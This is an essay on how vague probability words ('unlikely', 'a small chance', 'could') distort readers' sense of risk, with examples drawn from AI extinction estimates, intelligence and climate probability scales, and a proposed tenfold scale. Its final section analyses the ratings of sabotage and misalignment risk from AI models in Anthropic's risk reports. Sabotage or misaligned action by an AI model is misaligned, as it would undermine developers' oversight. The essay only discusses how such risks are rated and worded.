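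*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, by Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, applied this test to low-probability phrases of the kind that matter for AI. The first experiment had 301 participants in Britain. In a separate task, participants saw a graph of scientific projections, then picked a rise in sea level to complete a sentence containing one of these phrases.

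| Phrase | Average probability | Chose a reason against the event | Chose a sea-level rise outside the projected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 19% | 91% | 61% |
| The likelihood is low | 18% | 86% | 40% |
| There is a small probability | 15% | 43% | 21% |
| There is a small possibility | 15% | 21% | 23% |

The differences in average probability were not statistically significant. In a second experiment with 481 people, "unlikely" conveyed a slightly higher probability than "a small possibility" (24% against 19%). Yet 97% of people explained "unlikely" with a reason the event wouldn't happen, compared with 20% for "a small possibility".

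Juanchich and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which players of a computer game were less likely to evacuate an area when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability". The evidence on worry is more mixed. Wording made no difference to concern about 3 °C of global warming in one experiment with 802 people, but the positive wording produced more concern in a later experiment with 873 people.

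"Unlikely" also sounds like disagreement. When participants imagined a televised discussion among climate scientists, 53% thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" disagreed with the others, compared with 26% when the scientist said there was "a small probability" of it. This may reflect ordinary usage. In a 2010 experiment, people more often described a 30% probability as "unlikely" if someone had just said 50%, and as "a chance" if someone had just said 10%.

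Two AI researchers who both put the risk of extinction at 1% can sound like opponents to a listener who hears only the phrases they use. One, replying to Roman Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99%, might call extinction "unlikely". The other, replying to someone who thinks extinction is impossible, might say there is "a small chance" of it.

Repeating a phrase can change how probable people think an event is. In *Combining verbal forecasts* (Teigen, Juanchich and Løhre, 2022), people read one analyst's prediction about a share price and then an identical one from a second analyst. They thought a rise more probable after the second analyst also said there was "a chance" of one, but less probable after the second also said it was "not completely certain". This happened even though, on average, they took "a chance" to mean 42% and "not completely certain" to mean 52%. Someone who reads five articles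 saying there is "a chance" of an AI catastrophe may therefore end up more worried than any of the people quoted, even if all five articles quote the same estimate.

Directionality also affects who gets credit afterwards. In an early study, Teigen described one forecaster who said it was "possible" that the oil price would reach $20 and another who said this was "not quite certain". Two thirds of one group thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Teigen told another group that the price had reached $20, and two thirds of them said the first forecaster had been more right. That forecaster's phrase pointed towards the event, even though it conveyed a lower probability.

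### "Can" and "could"

People often explain a risk without using any of the usually listed probability phrases. In a study that Teigen summarised in his lecture, people explained why activities such as mountain climbing and drinking alcohol were or were not risky. They always mentioned the severity of the harm but mentioned its probability in less than 10% to 15% of cases. Usually they said "can" instead, as in "you can fall and be killed".

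People tend to use "can" for the most extreme outcome available. Teigen and Filkuková (2013), in *Can > Will*, told people that a set of laptop batteries had lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, and asked them to complete sentences about how long a battery "will" or "can" last. People wrote that a battery will last 1.5 or 2.5 hours but can last 3.5 hours. In studies of this type, as few as 5% to 10% of the batteries lasted that long. Speakers therefore use "can" for outcomes that are rare because they are extreme, but listeners take it to mean that the outcome is fairly probable.

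Teigen, Filkuková and Hohle (2018), in *It can become 5 °C warmer*, found the same pattern in climate forecasts in both Norwegian and English, with "could", "may" and "possible" as well as "can". Warnings about AI often have this form. Outcomes of AI development range from great benefits to human extinction, and a speaker who says what AI "could" do will tend to pick something near the bad end. Paul Christiano may have used "could" to mean only that mass death is the worst outcome he takes seriously, though many readers would take it to mean even odds.

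People also seem to call an outcome "likely" when it is typical of the range of possible outcomes. Teigen and colleagues showed people a graph of the possible costs of a highway. The band from $100 million to $110 million had a 16% probability, and 79% of participants called a cost in that band likely. Few said the same about the very high or the very low costs, although each of those groups also had a 16% probability. Extinction is an extreme outcome, so someone who gives it a 16% probability may well call it "not likely", while calling a middling future with the same probability "likely".

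### A 1% risk of extinction in two sentences

A researcher who thinks there is a 1% probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 could say "there is a small chance AI causes extinction" or "extinction from AI is unlikely". The table shows how a reader might interpret each sentence, based on the closest phrases that researchers have tested.

| Effect on the reader | "A small chance" | "Unlikely" | Evidence |
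|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the reader infers | About 15% to 19% | About 19% to 24% | Measured for phrases in a climate study, inferred for AI |
| What the reader thinks about | Mostly how it might happen | Why it won't happen | Measured for floods, inferred for AI |
| Effect of the reader's own prior opinion | Probably small | Probably small | Measured for other low terms, inferred here |
| Effect of severity | Raises the number | Raises the number | Measured for environmental harm, inferred for extinction |
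| Support for precautions | Higher | Lower | Measured in the landslide game, inferred for AI policy |

The measured averages are 15 to 24 times as high as the researcher's own estimate. A reader who takes "a small chance" to mean 15% would place the researcher with Geoffrey Hinton, who says 10% to 20%, rather than near the superforecasters, whose median in the 2022 tournament was 0.38%. In the experiments that Wallsten and Budescu describe, interpretations also shifted towards 50%, and the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports the same shift for climate phrases.

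How people interpret "unlikely" depends on how they are asked. When asked for a number, they say about 20%, but when asked for an example of an unlikely rise in sea level, about 60% of them choose one that none of the projections included, which suggests a probability near zero. Someone who reads the researcher's sentence could therefore put the risk of extinction at 20% in a survey and then treat extinction as something that won't happen. Neither response matches the researcher's 1%, and a survey that asked only for a number would miss the second one.

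Journalists faced almost exactly this choice in May 2025, when two meteorological agencies forecast a 1% probability of a year at least 2 °C warmer than pre-industrial times before 2030. Carrier Management (2025) called this "a chance — albeit slight". The Oregon broadcaster KTVZ called the possibility "remote" but also gave the 1% and described this "non-zero" chance as significant. KTVZ's readers could check the adjectives against the number, but a reader who saw only "a chance — albeit slight" might well have inferred a probability above 10%.

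### Whether numbers avoid these effects

If the researcher says "1%", readers no longer have to guess the number. They still have to decide how much a 1% risk matters, and some of the same influences affect that judgment.

Numbers also have a direction, usually a positive one, meaning that they draw attention to the event happening. When Juanchich and colleagues told people that global warming had a "10–33% probability" of reaching 3 °C, 79% said the statement drew attention to warming reaching that level. The figure was 75% for "a small probability" and 34% for "unlikely". A stated 1% chance of extinction probably directs attention more as "a small chance" does than as "unlikely" does, although people would have to read it as a much lower probability. A speaker can reverse the direction by giving the same forecast as a 99% chance that AI does not cause extinction.

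Adding "over" or "under" to a number also affects whether readers focus on why an event might happen or why it might not. In an experiment described in Teigen's 2022 review, people who read that a glacier had an "over 30%" chance of shrinking to half its size mostly gave reasons why it would melt. Those who read "under 50%" mostly gave reasons why the melting would slow, although a 40% chance fits both descriptions. Evan Hubinger's "over 10%" is therefore a warning as well as an estimate, and "under 20%" would have sounded reassuring even if he had the same probability in mind.

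Context affects how large a number seems. In *The interpretation of "likely" depends on context, but "70%" is 70%*, Windschitl and Weber gave people experts' numerical forecasts and asked them to rate, on scales without numbers, how certain the events felt. The ratings varied with the context. Patt and Schrag, in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, recount a related experiment in which people read a numerical probability of catching malaria on a trip. They later remembered a higher number if the trip was to Calcutta than if it was to Honolulu. So readers can remember a number as closer to what they expected, much as they interpret a vague phrase to fit their expectations when they first read it.

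Readers also judge a number by comparing it with others nearby. *Context and the Interpretation of Likelihood Information* (Windschitl, Martin and Flugstad, 2002) reports four experiments with fictitious diseases, in which people judged women's vulnerability to a disease by comparing its rate among women with its rate among men. The same rate for women seemed more worrying when the rate for men was lower. A 1% risk of extinction from AI could likewise seem small next to Hinton's estimate but large next to the chance of a plane crash.

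Verbal labels can have a similar effect even when the exact number is given. People rated complications that affected 2 in 1,000 patients as worse when the label was "high risk" than when it was "low risk". On one proposed medical scale, which Teigen cites, anything above 1% would be a high risk and only risks below 0.01% would be low. Yet students and doctors take "low risk" to mean about 5% to 10%. A laboratory that writes "low risk (0.5%)" is using the label in its everyday sense, but the risk would be moderate on that medical scale.

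People's reactions to very small probabilities also don't shrink in proportion to the numbers. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated from choices between gambles that people give a stated 1% chance of a loss about the weight that a 4% chance deserves. *Over-Representation of Extreme Events in Decision Making* (Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu, 2018) suggests this is because people have time to imagine only a few outcomes before they decide, and are more likely to imagine extreme ones. This is a reasonable use of limited time, since the most important possibilities get considered, but it makes rare disasters count for too much.

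A simplified version of their model shows what this could mean for extinction. Suppose people imagine each outcome in proportion to its probability multiplied by how extreme it is, and extinction is 1,000 times as extreme as the alternative. At a stated probability of 1%, extinction has a weight of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 and the alternative has a weight of 0.99, so people imagine extinction about 91% of the time. At 0.1%, the weights are 1 and 0.999, so they imagine it about half the time. A tenfold difference in the forecast therefore produces less than a twofold difference in how often people imagine extinction. The factor of 1,000 is arbitrary and the model describes decisions in general, so this only illustrates how people could miss a large difference between two small probabilities.

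In a 2001 experiment, Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman told different groups that a chemical plant posed a risk of death of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. The groups judged the plant about equally safe. People could tell the risks apart once the researchers added detailed comparisons with car accidents. Many readers who see only the number may react to a 0.1% risk of extinction much as they would to 1%, so a writer who gives that estimate would do well to compare it with a familiar risk.

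## Phrases tied to fixed numerical ranges

A writer who wants to keep using probability phrases can define each one by publishing the number or range it stands for. Sherman Kent tried to do this after the Yugoslavia estimate, and American and British intelligence agencies and the United Nations' climate panel now do it as official policy. Most readers still interpret the phrases in their own way unless the numbers appear in the same sentence. The lowest cutoffs on the official scales are also too high to separate many of the estimates people give for AI catastrophe.

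### Kent's chart

Kent and his colleague Max Foster, a lawyer on the Board of National Estimates, began with 11 phrases that seemed to express 11 levels of probability, and attached odds to each. They soon saw that the evidence behind an intelligence estimate was rarely good enough to distinguish one level from the next, and that even when it was, the phrase couldn't convey that much precision to a reader. So they started again from the numbers, with five levels.

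| Phrase | Probability | Range this implies |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93%, give or take about 6 | 87–99% |
| Probable | 75%, give or take about 12 | 63–87% |
| Chances about even | 50%, give or take about 10 | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 30%, give or take about 10 | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 7%, give or take about 5 | 2–12% |

The chart has gaps. A 15% chance has no phrase, and neither does anything between impossibility and 2%.

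Kent kept "possible" off the chart. He wanted analysts to use it only for important events whose odds they couldn't estimate, to signal that readers should make contingency plans. He also banned modifiers, which ruled out "serious possibility". He noted with approval that statisticians sometimes define "possible" as "non-zero probability". Under his rules, Demis Hassabis's "non-zero" is the right expression for someone who can't say whether the risk is closer to 1% or 50%, while anyone with a rough idea of the odds should pick a phrase from the chart.

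Kent accepted that nobody could write readable prose with only five phrases, so he allowed synonyms, and the list kept growing. "Virtually certain" and "highly likely" became synonyms for "almost certain", "we believe" and "we estimate" for "probable", and "we doubt" for "probably not". As Kent remembered it, General Smith, the head of the CIA, introduced "we believe" in a handwritten revision, and no one was in a position to tell him it broke the rules. Combining synonyms also caused trouble. A reader who took the chart literally could understand "we believe it likely" as 75% of 75%, or about 56%, even though the writer had added "we believe" only to sound modest.

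The chart never became official. Some offices pinned it to the wall, and supporters wanted it inside the back cover of every estimate, but others ignored it or laughed. The most determined opponents were a group Kent called the "poets", one of whom accused him of trying to give language a "bogus precision". Kent conceded that many readers are poets too, and will miss a word's exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses it. After Foster left, Kent gave up on an agreed vocabulary and instead pestered his colleagues one at a time.

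Other parts of the intelligence agencies had their own definitions that didn't match. Photo-interpreters, for example, used "possible" for roughly what Kent called "probable". In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines, according to a history published by the CIA. But as late as 2007 the National Intelligence Council ranked its probability terms without giving them numbers, as Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) note in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*.

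### Three official scales

American intelligence analysts use the seven bands in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) signed in January 2015 and has since amended. Britain's Defence Intelligence developed a "probability yardstick" in the early 2000s, and the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives the current version. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses a third scale, which Allan, Arias and colleagues set out in *Summary for Policymakers* (2021). That version is the latest in a finished IPCC climate science report, as experts were still reviewing a first draft of the next one in autumn 2026, according to the IPCC (2026).

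| US Directive 203 | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain: 95–99% | Almost certain: about 95% to under 100% | Virtually certain: 99–100% |
| Very likely: 80–95% | Highly likely: about 80–90% | Very likely: 90–100% |
| Likely: 55–80% | Likely: about 55–75% | Likely: 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance: 45–55% | Realistic possibility: about 40% to under 50% | About as likely as not: 33–66% |
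| Unlikely: 20–45% | Unlikely: about 25–35% | Unlikely: 0–33% |
| Very unlikely: 5–20% | Highly unlikely: about 10–20% | Very unlikely: 0–10% |
| Almost no chance: 1–5% | Remote chance: above 0% to about 5% | Exceptionally unlikely: 0–1% |

The IPCC has three further terms for occasional use: "extremely likely" (95–100%), "more likely than not" (over 50%) and "extremely unlikely" (0–5%).

The same probability can be described differently on the three scales. A 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one and "about as likely as not" to a climate scientist. The UK ranges have gaps between them, and no term covers exactly 50%. The IPCC's ranges overlap, and "unlikely" covers everything from 0 to 33%, so it is technically correct for a chance of one in a million. Readers can infer a narrower range only if they trust the writer to have picked the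 narrowest term that fits.

The UK government says it uses words because a figure such as 55% would look too precise for judgements that mostly don't rest on quantitative data. It also says that analysts using the yardstick have to make a clear judgement, and it criticises sentences such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen", which hint at a probability without giving one. Paul Christiano's warning that "most people could die" if we lose control of superintelligence has this form.

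A published scale can make writers accountable even if readers ignore it. If an American analyst calls 100 events "likely", between 55 and 80 of them should happen, and a reviewer can count how many did. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. The bands lose some of the information in the analyst's original judgement, but they can be checked against outcomes, unlike "serious possibility".

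This only works if writers use the scale. A former American analyst who wrote and edited thousands of assessments says that only a tiny percentage of them applied the directive's framework. The analyst's article in The Cipher Brief, *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, proposes replacing the seven bands with four. Fewer bands would probably be easier to use. But one of the four is "possible", defined as 30–50%, and readers disagree about that word more than almost any other. According to Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?*, critics said that the climate panel's authors also applied their rules for expressing uncertainty inconsistently in the report before last.

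### Whether readers follow the scales

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) tested the IPCC's scale on 223 people from a university community in Illinois. Participants read 13 sentences based on the panel's 2007 report. For each, they gave the lowest, best and highest probability they thought the report's authors had in mind. One group saw only the sentences, while a second could open the official table at any time by clicking a button.

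The researchers called an answer consistent with the scale if the person's whole range, from lowest to highest, fell inside the official one.

| Phrase | Consistent without the table | Consistent with the table |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely (over 90%) | 3% | 6% |
| Likely (over 66%) | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely (under 33%) | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely (under 10%) | 5% | 8% |

The test is strict, since a range of 8% to 12% for "very unlikely" would fail. But about half of the people who had the table gave ranges for "very unlikely" entirely above 10%, so even their lowest estimates were outside the definition, which they could look up with one click.

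Confusing grammar is probably not the main cause of this. To get enough examples of each phrase, the researchers had rewritten some sentences as double negatives, such as one saying it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent". But they found no systematic differences between sentences that used the same phrase.

A much larger study in 2014 had almost 11,000 valid responses from 25 samples of the public, covering 24 countries and 17 languages. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, reports that people in every sample took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel's authors intended.

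### Printing the range beside the phrase

In the 2009 and 2014 studies, some people saw the range inside each sentence, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", and their answers matched the official meanings better. In the 2014 study, they also distinguished more clearly between the phrases, and speakers of different languages agreed more closely on what the phrases meant. Wintle and colleagues found a similar improvement with the American scale.

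These studies did not show whether the phrase adds anything once the number is there. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested this with 1,202 Americans and Canadians. Participants first saw NATO's scale, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. They then read an analyst's forecast of the chance that half of 1,000 civilians in a humanitarian crisis would survive, or that half would die. For some people the forecast used only the phrase "likely" or "unlikely", for some it used only the matching range, and for some it used both. The table gives results for the roughly 900 people who had seen NATO's scale with its numbers.

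| What the forecast contained | Best estimate inside the official range | Best estimate within a point of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase only | 40% | 37% |
| Phrase and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 6% |

People who saw only a phrase gave median answers of about 50% for both "likely" and "unlikely", although they had looked at the definitions moments before. The word "half" in the forecast may have led some people to answer 50%, which would make the result look worse than it would for an ordinary sentence, but people who saw a range read the same word and rarely answered 50%. About 11% of the phrase-only group gave 50% as their lowest, best and highest estimates. Mandel and Irwin suggest that these people may not translate such phrases into numbers at all.

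The researchers also removed the numbers from the scale for half of the people who saw only a phrase, leaving a ranked list of words. Removing the numbers made no significant difference to these people's best estimates, so a definition printed elsewhere in a document seems to have very little effect. People who chose to look at the scale again before answering did somewhat better, but still worse than people who had the range in front of them.

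Adding the phrase to the range did not improve agreement, and in another experiment it made people's estimates less accurate. Mandel and Irwin describe a 2016 study by Knapp and colleagues about the risks of a cancer treatment. People overestimated the risks when they read "up to 1 in 10", and overestimated them far more when they read "common" with the same number.

The main reason to keep the phrase is that many people prefer words, and Budescu thinks a combined format would appeal to readers with different preferences. But the combined format also creates a new ambiguity. A reader who sees "unlikely (20–45%)" may conclude that the analyst is unsure where in that range the probability lies, when the analyst believes it is about 22% and is only quoting the word's definition. Budescu would let authors narrow the range when the evidence allows, as in "likely (65–75%)". He also advised the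 panel always to print a range beside the phrase and to change its thresholds to fit ordinary usage, but the panel's 2021 report kept the old thresholds and explained them in a footnote.

The 2014 study and Mandel and Irwin's study both put the phrase before the number. Neither tested the opposite order, as in "10–40% (unlikely)", which might work better because readers would have the number in mind before "unlikely" made them think of reasons the event won't happen. Leaving out the phrase would avoid the problem, and in Mandel and Irwin's results it did not reduce agreement.

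### A scale built from ordinary usage

Readers might follow a scale more closely if it matched what they already thought the words meant. Ho and colleagues built such a scale from the American answers in the 2014 study. They calculated a membership curve for each person and phrase, averaged each phrase's curves across people, and assigned each probability to the phrase whose average curve was highest at that point.

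| Phrase | IPCC definition | Range fitted to American readers |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 75–100% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 40–75% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 15–40% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 0–15% |

They then checked both scales against the best estimates of British and Australian participants. About a quarter of those estimates fell inside the IPCC's ranges and 40% to 50% fell inside the fitted ranges, even though the participants could consult the IPCC's table and had never seen the fitted one.

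Some of this improvement comes from the fitted scale having no gap in the middle. With only four phrases, the IPCC's definitions leave out everything from 33% to 66%, so a person who answered 50% for "likely" counted as disagreeing. On the fitted scale, the same answer counted as agreement. But the fitted scale also allows a writer to call a 42% chance "likely", which would surprise many people.

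A second study avoided this problem by including a phrase for even odds. Ho and colleagues fitted a scale to the judgements of 34 Canadian intelligence analysts and tested it on 27 British ones. The British analysts' readings fell inside the fitted ranges 79% of the time, compared with 53% for the American scale and 56% for the British scale then in use. For most phrases, their readings agreed better with the American scale than with the British one. The UK government now says that its ranges match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible.

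For a rare catastrophe, though, fitting the scale to ordinary usage makes matters worse. The lowest phrase Ho and colleagues tested was "remote chance". On average, the Canadian analysts chose 23% as the best match for it and the British analysts chose 17%, though individuals differed widely. A scale based on this usage could not use "remote chance" for a 1% risk, let alone a 0.1% risk.

### AI catastrophe on the official scales

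The next table applies the three scales to people's estimates of the risk of AI catastrophe, using the narrowest IPCC term that fits. The estimates concern different events and deadlines, so the table shows only which words correspond to each number on each scale.

| Estimate | US | UK | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% (Dario Amodei) | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| 3% (AI experts' median, 2022 tournament) | Almost no chance | Remote chance | Extremely unlikely |
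| 0.12% (skeptics' final median, 2023 project) | No term | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely |
| 0.001% (hypothetical) | No term | Remote chance | Exceptionally unlikely |

Amodei puts the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, which he could correctly call "unlikely" on all three scales. Most people would find that word reassuring, but few would be reassured by the number. An AI expert who put the risk at 3% would have to say "almost no chance" on the American scale, which sounds like a dismissal of the danger.

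The scales also don't distinguish between small probabilities. The American scale has no phrase for probabilities below 1%, though an analyst would presumably use "almost no chance". The other two scales use the same phrase for 0.1% and 0.001%. In a world of eight billion people, a 0.1% chance of extinction corresponds to eight million expected deaths, and a 0.001% chance to 80,000. A government might reasonably spend very different amounts on preventing these two risks.

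The difference between 0.1% and 0.001% hardly matters for most forecasts. An analyst asked whether a government will fall can seldom tell the two apart, and the minister reading the forecast would usually do the same thing in either case. The difference matters when the harm is so large that even a tiny probability can justify action. The IPCC has a separate label for such cases, "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", but defines it to include outcomes whose probability is either low or "not well known". A reader therefore can't tell whether the panel thinks an outcome is improbable or doesn't know how probable it is.

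The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses no term from these scales when it summarises expert opinion on loss of control, and its phrase "sufficiently likely that they merit attention" has no counterpart on them. It could use defined phrases even though experts disagree. For example, it could say that some experts consider loss of control exceptionally unlikely (under 1%) and others consider it about as likely as not (33–66%), if those were their views. Readers would then know roughly how far apart the two groups were, but not how much estimates below 1% differed from each other.

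### A scale with tenfold steps

A logarithmic scale would fix the low end by making the probabilities in each level a tenth of those in the previous level. If p is the probability written as a decimal, the level is −log₁₀(p), rounded down. For 0.12%, p is 0.0012 and −log₁₀(p) is about 2.9, so the level is 2.

| Level | Probability | As odds | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Over 10% | More than 1 in 10 | Amodei (25%), concerned experts (20%) |
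| 1 | Over 1%, up to 10% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | AI experts, 2022 tournament (3%) |
| 2 | Over 0.1%, up to 1% | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | Superforecasters, 2022 tournament (0.38%), skeptics (0.12%) |
| 3 | Over 0.01%, up to 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | An estimate of 0.1% |
| 4 | Over 0.001%, up to 0.01% | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | An estimate of 0.005% |
| 5 | 0.001% or less | 1 in 100,000 or less | An estimate of 0.001% |

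Level 0 is too wide to use alone because it includes both 11% and 90%. For probabilities above 10%, it would make sense to switch to ordinary bands like those in Directive 203.

Forecasters may not be able to tell these levels apart, which was Kent's reason for abandoning his own 11 levels. But the steps between levels are very large. The final estimates of the skeptics and the concerned experts in the 2023 project differed by a factor of about 170, which is more than two levels, so a forecaster who could only say "level 2 or 3" would still tell readers which side of that disagreement they were on.

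The levels would need labels that readers don't already interpret in their own way. European drug labelling, for example, uses tenfold steps with names such as "common", "rare" and "very rare", the last meaning fewer than 1 patient in 10,000. Research that Ho and colleagues cite found that people's understanding of these terms did not match the official definitions. The odds would be safer labels, so a report would say "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100" rather than use a word such as "rare".

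Every rating would also need a defined event and a deadline. A risk of 0.1% a year is level 3, but if it stays the same for 75 years, the total is 1 − 0.999⁷⁵, or about 7%, which is level 1. Two laboratories that agreed about the danger could give ratings two levels apart if one was thinking of the next year and the other of the rest of the century.

Even with clear labels, readers might react to different levels in much the same way, as people did in the chemical plant experiment. Each level would therefore need a comparison with a familiar risk over the same period, and someone would have to test the comparisons on readers before a laboratory or government adopted the scale. Ho and colleagues found that most organisations with a probability scale had adopted it without testing it on readers.

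## Undefined ratings in Anthropic's catastrophic risk reports

Since October 2025, Anthropic has published a series of reports on whether its AI models could contribute to a catastrophe. The August 2026 edition contains 186 pages of evidence and argument, but states its conclusions as ratings such as "low" and "very low". Anthropic's summaries don't give numerical ranges for these words or refer readers to a published scale.

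### The ratings from October 2025 to September 2026

In the first report of the series, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4, the company's most capable model when they started drafting. They concluded that there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of misaligned actions that could contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Misaligned actions are roughly those that go against what the developers intend.

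In February 2026 the first full report, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), covered four kinds of catastrophic risk and rated each separately.

| Kind of risk | Rating in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research and development | Very low |
| Known types of chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty |

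Much like "non-zero", "not negligible" rules out only the smallest probabilities. The rating for automated research is "very low" without "not negligible", so readers have to guess whether Anthropic considers that risk negligible.

Later documents updated the sabotage rating under the broader name of misalignment or alignment risk. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered Claude Mythos Preview in April. Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026), a technical document that accompanies a new model, for Claude Sonnet 5 in June and another for Claude Opus 5 in July. It published its second full report, also titled *Risk Report* (2026), on 14 August and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September.

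| Date | Model | Rating of misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and the unreleased "Model 2" | Low |
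| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Low rather than very low |

Readers can tell from the April rating that the risk went up, but not by how much. Mythos Preview could have been 10% riskier than Opus 4.6 or ten times riskier. Because "very low" has no upper limit, the risk could also rise several times and still be rated "very low". On a scale with published ranges, a large enough increase would require a different label.

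The August report has a section of definitions, which the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. They cover what counts as misalignment and when it is severe, pervasive or already known. None of the definitions he lists is for a probability phrase, although the report's headings also use "unlikely", "somewhat unlikely", "very unlikely" and "somewhat likely".

Anthropic comes closest to giving a scale in the February report, which describes two hypothetical situations. If models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed what they did, Anthropic would consider a serious impact "very unlikely". If models routinely did important technical work with very little oversight, it would consider one "highly plausible". Readers could use these as rough reference points, but the model Anthropic was rating fell somewhere between them. In the April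 update, Anthropic replaced "highly plausible" with "higher", which made the second reference point even less useful.

Bowman and colleagues come closest to explaining the lack of a number. They called their document a "risk report" because they were describing the existing level of risk, not arguing that it had reached a level fixed in advance. That is a good reason not to announce that a model has met a numerical safety target, but a weaker reason to leave out an estimate, since a description of the existing level could include one.

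### What event the ratings describe

Anthropic's ratings cover models it already has, including any harm those models do to the safety of later ones. They are not the company's view of catastrophic risk from AI in general. Dario Amodei's 25% and Evan Hubinger's "over 10%" are estimates of that broader risk, which includes much more powerful systems that nobody has built yet. Both estimates are therefore compatible with the ratings, including the "very low" for Opus 4, which Hubinger endorsed in an internal review he co-wrote.

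Even for existing models, the event in question can be an increase in the likelihood of a catastrophe rather than a catastrophe itself. In a footnote to the February report, Anthropic gave the example of sabotage that raises the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50% in relative terms. The 50% describes the size of the effect, not how likely the effect is.

It also makes the rating depend on another unstated probability. Suppose "very low" means a 1% chance that a model has this effect. If the chance of a global catastrophe is otherwise 10%, the effect would raise it to 15%, so the model adds 1% of 5 percentage points, or 0.05 points. If the chance is otherwise 0.1%, the model adds 0.0005 points. Two readers who agree on what "very low" means can therefore infer contributions that differ by a factor of 100 from the same rating.

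Anthropic also distinguishes between the risk its models add to the risk from other developers' models and the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The second could be much larger. The February report says it will address both, but its summary table has only one rating for each risk category and doesn't show which of the two the rating describes.

### "Low" and "very low" as synonyms

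Directly below that table, Anthropic wrote that "risks are low for each of our priority threat models", although three of the four ratings in the table were "very low". Bowman and colleagues had also used both terms, following their "very low" conclusion with a reference to several threats with "similar but low levels of absolute risk". METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used both "low" and "very low" for the same conclusion in its 2025 review of the pilot report.

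In ordinary English, anything very low is also low. But when "low" is also the name of the next level up, a reader can't tell whether a particular "low" includes "very low".

On 25 June 2026 Anthropic corrected the summary of its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, changing its description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the document (Anthropic, 2026). Seven weeks later the company raised its rating from "very low" to "low", and most of the press coverage led with the change, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described the risks as "still low" but not as low as in the previous report. That is a fair summary, but readers need both senses of "low" to understand it.

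The September system card leaves it unclear whether two risks had risen since February. In it, Anthropic wrote that it would "continue to assess" the risk from automated AI research as low, but the February rating was "very low". The card also describes the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons as "low, but still not negligible", where the February rating was "very low but not negligible". Both risks may have risen a level, or Anthropic may have been using "low" in the inclusive sense, as it had below the February table. However, the same summary uses "low" in the exclusive sense for alignment, with the phrase "low rather than very low".

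Readers who notice a change from "very low" to "low" have to guess its size. Under Mosteller and Youtz's rough rule for "very", someone who takes "low" to mean 10% would take "very low" to mean 5% and conclude that the risk had doubled. Anthropic may have meant a much larger increase, or hardly any.

### A rating raised for uncertainty

Anthropic's reason for the August change makes the change even harder to interpret. In a step of the core argument that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic concludes that its claims make the risk from the pathways it examined "very low". It then rates the risk "only low due to increased uncertainty", out of "an abundance of caution". The Next Web quotes another passage, in which Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". In September the company attributed the uncertainty to recent disclosures about models' behavior in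 cybersecurity evaluations.

So the rating combines how likely Anthropic thinks the harm is with how much it trusts its own judgement. This can be reasonable, because doubting an argument that a risk is small usually raises the estimate of that risk. Suppose the risk is 0.5% if Anthropic's argument is sound and 10% if it has a serious flaw. Someone who is 95% sure that the argument is sound should put the risk at 0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 1%. If the incidents reduce that person's trust in the argument to 80%, the estimate more than doubles to 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.4%, even though the argument itself has not changed.

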